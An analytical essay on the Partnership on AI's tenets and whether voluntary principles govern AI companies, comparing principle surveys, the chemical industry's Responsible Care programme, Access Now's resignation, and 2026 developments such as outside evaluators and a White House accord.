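The surveys classify the Partnership on AI in at least four ways. Zeng and colleagues group it with academia, nonprofits and non-governmental organisations, while Hagendorff puts it under industry. Clarke calls it a "joint association", the same label he gives the Future of Life Institute, and Floridi and Cowls call it a multi-stakeholder organisation. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, describe it as the one group that might be both truly global and multi-stakeholder, pointing to members such as UN agencies, the rights group Article 19, the BBC and the Chinese company Baidu.

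OpenAI makes the confusion plainer. Zeng and colleagues filed its charter under industry and the tenets under nonprofits, and Hagendorff did exactly the reverse.

Most of these labels fit the Partnership as it was by 2018. But a survey of documents should classify each one by who wrote it, and companies wrote the tenets, so "industry" is the best label. "Multi-stakeholder" describes the organisation that later adopted the tenets almost unchanged.

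Floridi and Cowls admitted only documents from multi-stakeholder organisations, so the tenets might not have qualified if judged by their authorship in 2016. Zeng and colleagues compared types of publisher and found that corporations mention collaboration more than others do, and privacy and security less. They grouped the tenets with texts from academia and nonprofits, although six technology companies wrote them and one tenet is entirely about cooperation. They also put the principles of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, in that group. Moving these two documents out of the group of thirteen would not overturn the result, but it would make the contrast less clear, because it rests on only ten corporate texts.

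### What agreement between documents proves

Floridi and Cowls found the overlap between their six documents "impressive and reassuring". It is reasonable to be reassured, because if engineers, legislators, philosophers and companies separately arrive at the same few ideas about what AI should be like, those ideas are less likely to be the preoccupation of one group. Floridi and Cowls also worried about a "market for principles", in which organisations pick the list that suits them, and a common framework would give them less room to do so.

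The argument is weakened by its reliance on the word "separately", because the documents share people as well as sentences. Francesca Rossi, who represented IBM at the founding of the Partnership, co-wrote a 2018 paper with twelve others for AI4People, a European forum on the social effects of AI. Luciano Floridi chaired the forum, Josh Cowls was its rapporteur, and the paper used the same five headings. Floridi also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose guidelines largely adopted the framework and in turn influenced the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

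Floridi and Cowls report all this openly. Their table lists three more documents, from AI4People, the Commission's group and the OECD, as covering all five headings. This is good evidence of the framework's influence, but no evidence that anyone else arrived at the headings independently.

Floridi's work had disclosed funding from Facebook and Google, both founding companies of the Partnership, and from a British research council. Nothing suggests that the money affected the marks, and the tenets ranked below four of the other five documents. Any favour would more plausibly lie in treating the tenets as a multi-stakeholder text, but researchers without such funding made the same choice.

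Double counting is a further problem. Hagendorff left out a book on AI ethics because it only repeated the Asilomar principles, but his 21 guidelines include the AI4People paper, which he describes as a meta-analysis of other principles, alongside the Asilomar principles and the Partnership's tenets themselves. He also chose documents for their prominence in international debate. Later drafters are most likely to have read famous documents, so a sample of obscure ones might agree less. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that their sample is also limited, since all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies.

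Documents that share a heading may still differ in substance. On explanation, tenet 7 goes no further than "explaining the technology". The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, encourages institutions to explain "the specific decisions that are made" as well as the general procedure. The Asilomar principles call for any AI involvement in a court's decision to come with an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, and UNI Global Union wants a recording device inside the system, an "ethical black box". A survey can count all four under the same heading. A bank that followed the computing association's version would tell a woman why it had refused her a loan, but one that followed only the tenet quite possibly would not.

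Floridi and Cowls concede that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things, and Fjeld and colleagues describe how the documents interpret the same themes differently. This inconsistency is one of the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's main objections to governing AI by principles.

The counts measure fairly well what people expected such a document to contain. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff compared. A later version of his comparison covered 22, and the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* gives 82% for privacy and for fairness, 77% for accountability and 54% for human oversight. By 2019, a company that published AI principles without mentioning fairness would have stood out. Few such documents existed in 2016, which may partly explain why the tenets omit it.

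## Can an industry govern itself by such principles?

Critics of self-governance call documents like the tenets "ethics washing", which means using ethical statements to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. They argue that nothing enforces the tenets, that unenforced principles do not change what companies do, and that such principles delay the laws that would. The evidence is strong for the first claim, mixed for the second and thin for the third.

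### Nothing enforces the tenets

Few defenders of the Partnership would deny this. The dispute is over how much it matters, and Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that it matters a great deal. He compares AI development with medicine, which also relies on a few broad principles. In his view they influence doctors because of four things that AI development lacks:

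- Common aims and fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty). A doctor has a patient, whose interests come first. A developer has clients, users and people the system affects, who may all want different things, and an employer whose main duty is to its shareholders.
- A professional history. Doctors have had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code on research ethics, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history.
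- Proven ways to turn principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, detailed policies and precedents, so clinicians rarely reason directly from a principle. Developers mostly have to decide for themselves what "fair" requires.
- Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit and lose the licence to practise. A computing association can expel a member, who can go on working because the job usually needs no licence.

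Mittelstadt concedes that medicine's standards have not prevented all negligence. Part of his case is also out of date, because he wrote that AI had no unified regulatory framework and the European Union now has one. But the tenets fit his description closely. They were written for competing companies, and each company can interpret them for itself.

In their survey of principles documents, Fjeld and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from similar facts. They treat principles as a starting point for governance, whose effect depends on the laws, policies and professional habits around them. The history of medicine supports this view, since the Hippocratic Oath is far older than any medical board. This was a good defence of the tenets in 2016, but it is weaker ten years later because the Partnership has still not attached a complaints procedure or a penalty to them.

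### Do unenforced principles change conduct?

Research on codes of ethics gives the critics some support. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. But that research is about employees, whereas the tenets are promises by companies.

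A closer parallel comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust chemical companies. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which was much more demanding than the tenets: every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, and its chief executive had to sign a yearly progress report. However, one of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes set no pollution targets, no outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

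*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other US chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from factories. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each factory's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A factory that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its kind. They then measured how each firm's score changed from year to year.

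Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. That gap is small, and it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. This comparison is a weak test, because it can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

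A comparison with the years before 1990 gave a similar result. After the programme started, non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts rose by roughly 11 percentage points, and members' rate by roughly 2. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made firms look alike from outside, so a poor performer could share the group's good reputation without improving.

King and Lenox warn against generalising from one programme and offer a counter-example, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear power companies govern themselves. The scholar Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A federal regulator backed the institute, which twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-governance may need sanctions from "informed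 outsiders", people who can see what a firm does and have no stake in excusing it.

King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. So a weak scheme can get better once somebody publishes its results. Nobody could run the same study on the tenets, because AI companies do not have to report harms the way factories report emissions.

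#### Access Now's resignation

The main evidence about the Partnership itself is the testimony of a member that left. When the digital rights group Access Now joined, it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", according to its *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It already thought ethical principles could only be a first step. Access Now resigned on 13 October 2020, after about a year.

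In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society groups systematically. Another reason it gave, which has little to do with enforcement, was that it wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership's publications could not match that position.

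This second reason makes the letter harder to use as evidence, because a group that wants bans was always likely to be disappointed by an organisation in which companies hold half the board seats. Still, the complaint about conduct came from an insider who had wanted the project to work. Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* that her staff worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, and that she hoped for results later. The same article reported that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders had little means of judging who was right.

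#### Google's change of mind

In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

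Google's removal of its weapons pledge probably does not conflict with tenet 6(5), which commits members to opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Most weapons violate neither, and withdrawing a promise not to build weapons is different from building them. The surveillance pledge is a less clear case, because surveillance that violates international norms would often violate human rights as well. As a member of the Partnership, Google is therefore arguably still bound by part of the surveillance pledge it deleted from its own principles.

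The episode does support the critics in another way, because Google could drop the pledge whenever it liked and the tenets gave nobody a procedure for objecting. Google's own staff had been the stronger check in 2018, when their protests preceded the company's decision not to renew the Pentagon contract. Mittelstadt saw some hope in such protests, but he thought it unacceptable for people's vital interests to depend on developers' consciences.

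#### The Partnership's practical work

Defenders can reply that the tenets were never meant to work alone, and that the Partnership has spent much of its time on more practical work. In 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems in use. This is the nearest thing AI has to the record of factory emissions that King and Lenox used, and it can include reports about a company's systems without the company's consent. But it depends heavily on news coverage, so it misses harms that no journalist hears about, and a rise in incidents may only reflect more reporting.

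In 2023 the Partnership published a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. It covers several issues, including consent and disclosure to audiences. Supporters, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, have since published case studies on how they applied it. Like the chemical executives' reports, these are self-reports, but they are public, so readers can compare them with the product. In 2025 the Partnership also reported on how model providers document their systems. Good documentation is useful to customers and auditors even if nobody is punished for failing to provide it.

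This work is evidence that the Partnership produces more than rhetoric, but it is weaker evidence that the Partnership changes how companies behave. A company that labels its synthetic images may have planned to do so anyway, and nobody seems to have compared members with similar companies that never joined.

### Do principles delay law?

Mittelstadt argues that self-regulatory codes give policy-makers a reason not to pursue new regulation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes the usual route to a law: someone notices a possible harm, researchers show that an industry's conduct causes it, and someone shows that a remedy is practical and affordable. A company can slow any of these steps by influencing research, without committing fraud.

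In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame published an insider's account in *The Intercept*. He had been a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito. He left that August, just after Ito apologised for his ties to Jeffrey Epstein, according to Moguldom's *How Big Tech Manipulates Academia To Avoid Regulation*. Ochigame granted that some research on AI ethics was useful, but wrote that most of the well-funded work suited the technology lobby, which wanted "to voluntarily or moderately adjust, rather than legally restrict" controversial technologies (quoted in Kalbag, *How Big Tech Manipulates Academia to Avoid Regulation*). DataEthics' *Follow the Money* repeats one of his examples, a $27 million fund for AI ethics at MIT and Harvard whose first director had led Google's public policy on AI.

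The Partnership's position on criminal justice fits this account badly. Some US courts use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing, to help decide who stays in jail before trial. According to VentureBeat, the Partnership opposed using algorithms for this purpose at all, which goes well beyond a moderate adjustment. But none of the founding companies had built its business on such scores, so they gave up little by opposing them. Facial recognition, which some of them sold, would have been a harder test.

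Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies' involvement in university research with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies delayed regulation by confusing scientists and the public. The comparison gives a good reason to worry about who pays for AI ethics, including at the Partnership, which gets about half its revenue from companies, but it doesn't show that the money had the same effect. Tobacco companies wanted people to doubt that smoking was harmful, whereas the Partnership often draws attention to the harms of AI in its own publications.

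The founders' statement that the Partnership did not intend to lobby is a poor answer to these critics. Ochigame objects to the influence of industry-friendly research and voluntary promises, which doesn't depend on lobbying, and the member companies can still lobby for themselves.

The Partnership gave a better answer when it helped draft the EU's code of practice for AI models. The code is formally voluntary, but the European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A voluntary document has become part of how the Commission applies the EU AI Act, much as Fjeld and colleagues said principles might. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next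 Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. California has also passed a law on the most advanced models, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines it.

Ten years of principles did not prevent regulation, but we can't tell from these laws whether it would have come sooner without the principles. To find out, we would need evidence such as a legislator on record as dropping a bill because the industry had made promises.

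The United States comes closest to such a case. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation. Even here the cause is unclear. A draft executive order on federal oversight had already failed to win enough support inside the administration, so the accord may have filled the gap left by that failure.

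### Self-governance in late 2026

Companies still sign principles documents. On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* announced ten principles that came out of a meeting with King Charles III. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, which all helped found the Partnership, took part in developing them. The principles cover human control and fairness, both missing from the tenets, but like the tenets they avoid prescribing a regulatory system. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

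In a plan that goes further, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are discussing a standards body based on a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

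Their model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, but the resemblance is partial. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine and expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight as well, but now plan to go ahead without it. A voluntary body would also have no power over a company that stayed out. Meta might stay out, since *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

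Two of the companies have meanwhile given outside assessors access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

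| Arrangement | Who can inspect | Who can publish | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenets, 2016 | Nobody has a right to | Each member decides what to disclose | Nobody |
| Planned standards body | Probably the auditors it certifies | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Six METR staff, with employee-like access; other evaluators get less | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions; others have more limited rights | Nobody |
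| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Nobody |

METR's staff at Anthropic come close to the informed outsiders King and Lenox had in mind. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, and publicity can hurt a company that depends on trust. Anthropic compared the staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

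The White House accord may spread outside inspection to more companies. Its signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Independent committees to review compliance are due a month later. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* described it as a set of voluntary standards, and LaCasse reported that nobody yet knew what would happen to a company that missed the deadlines.
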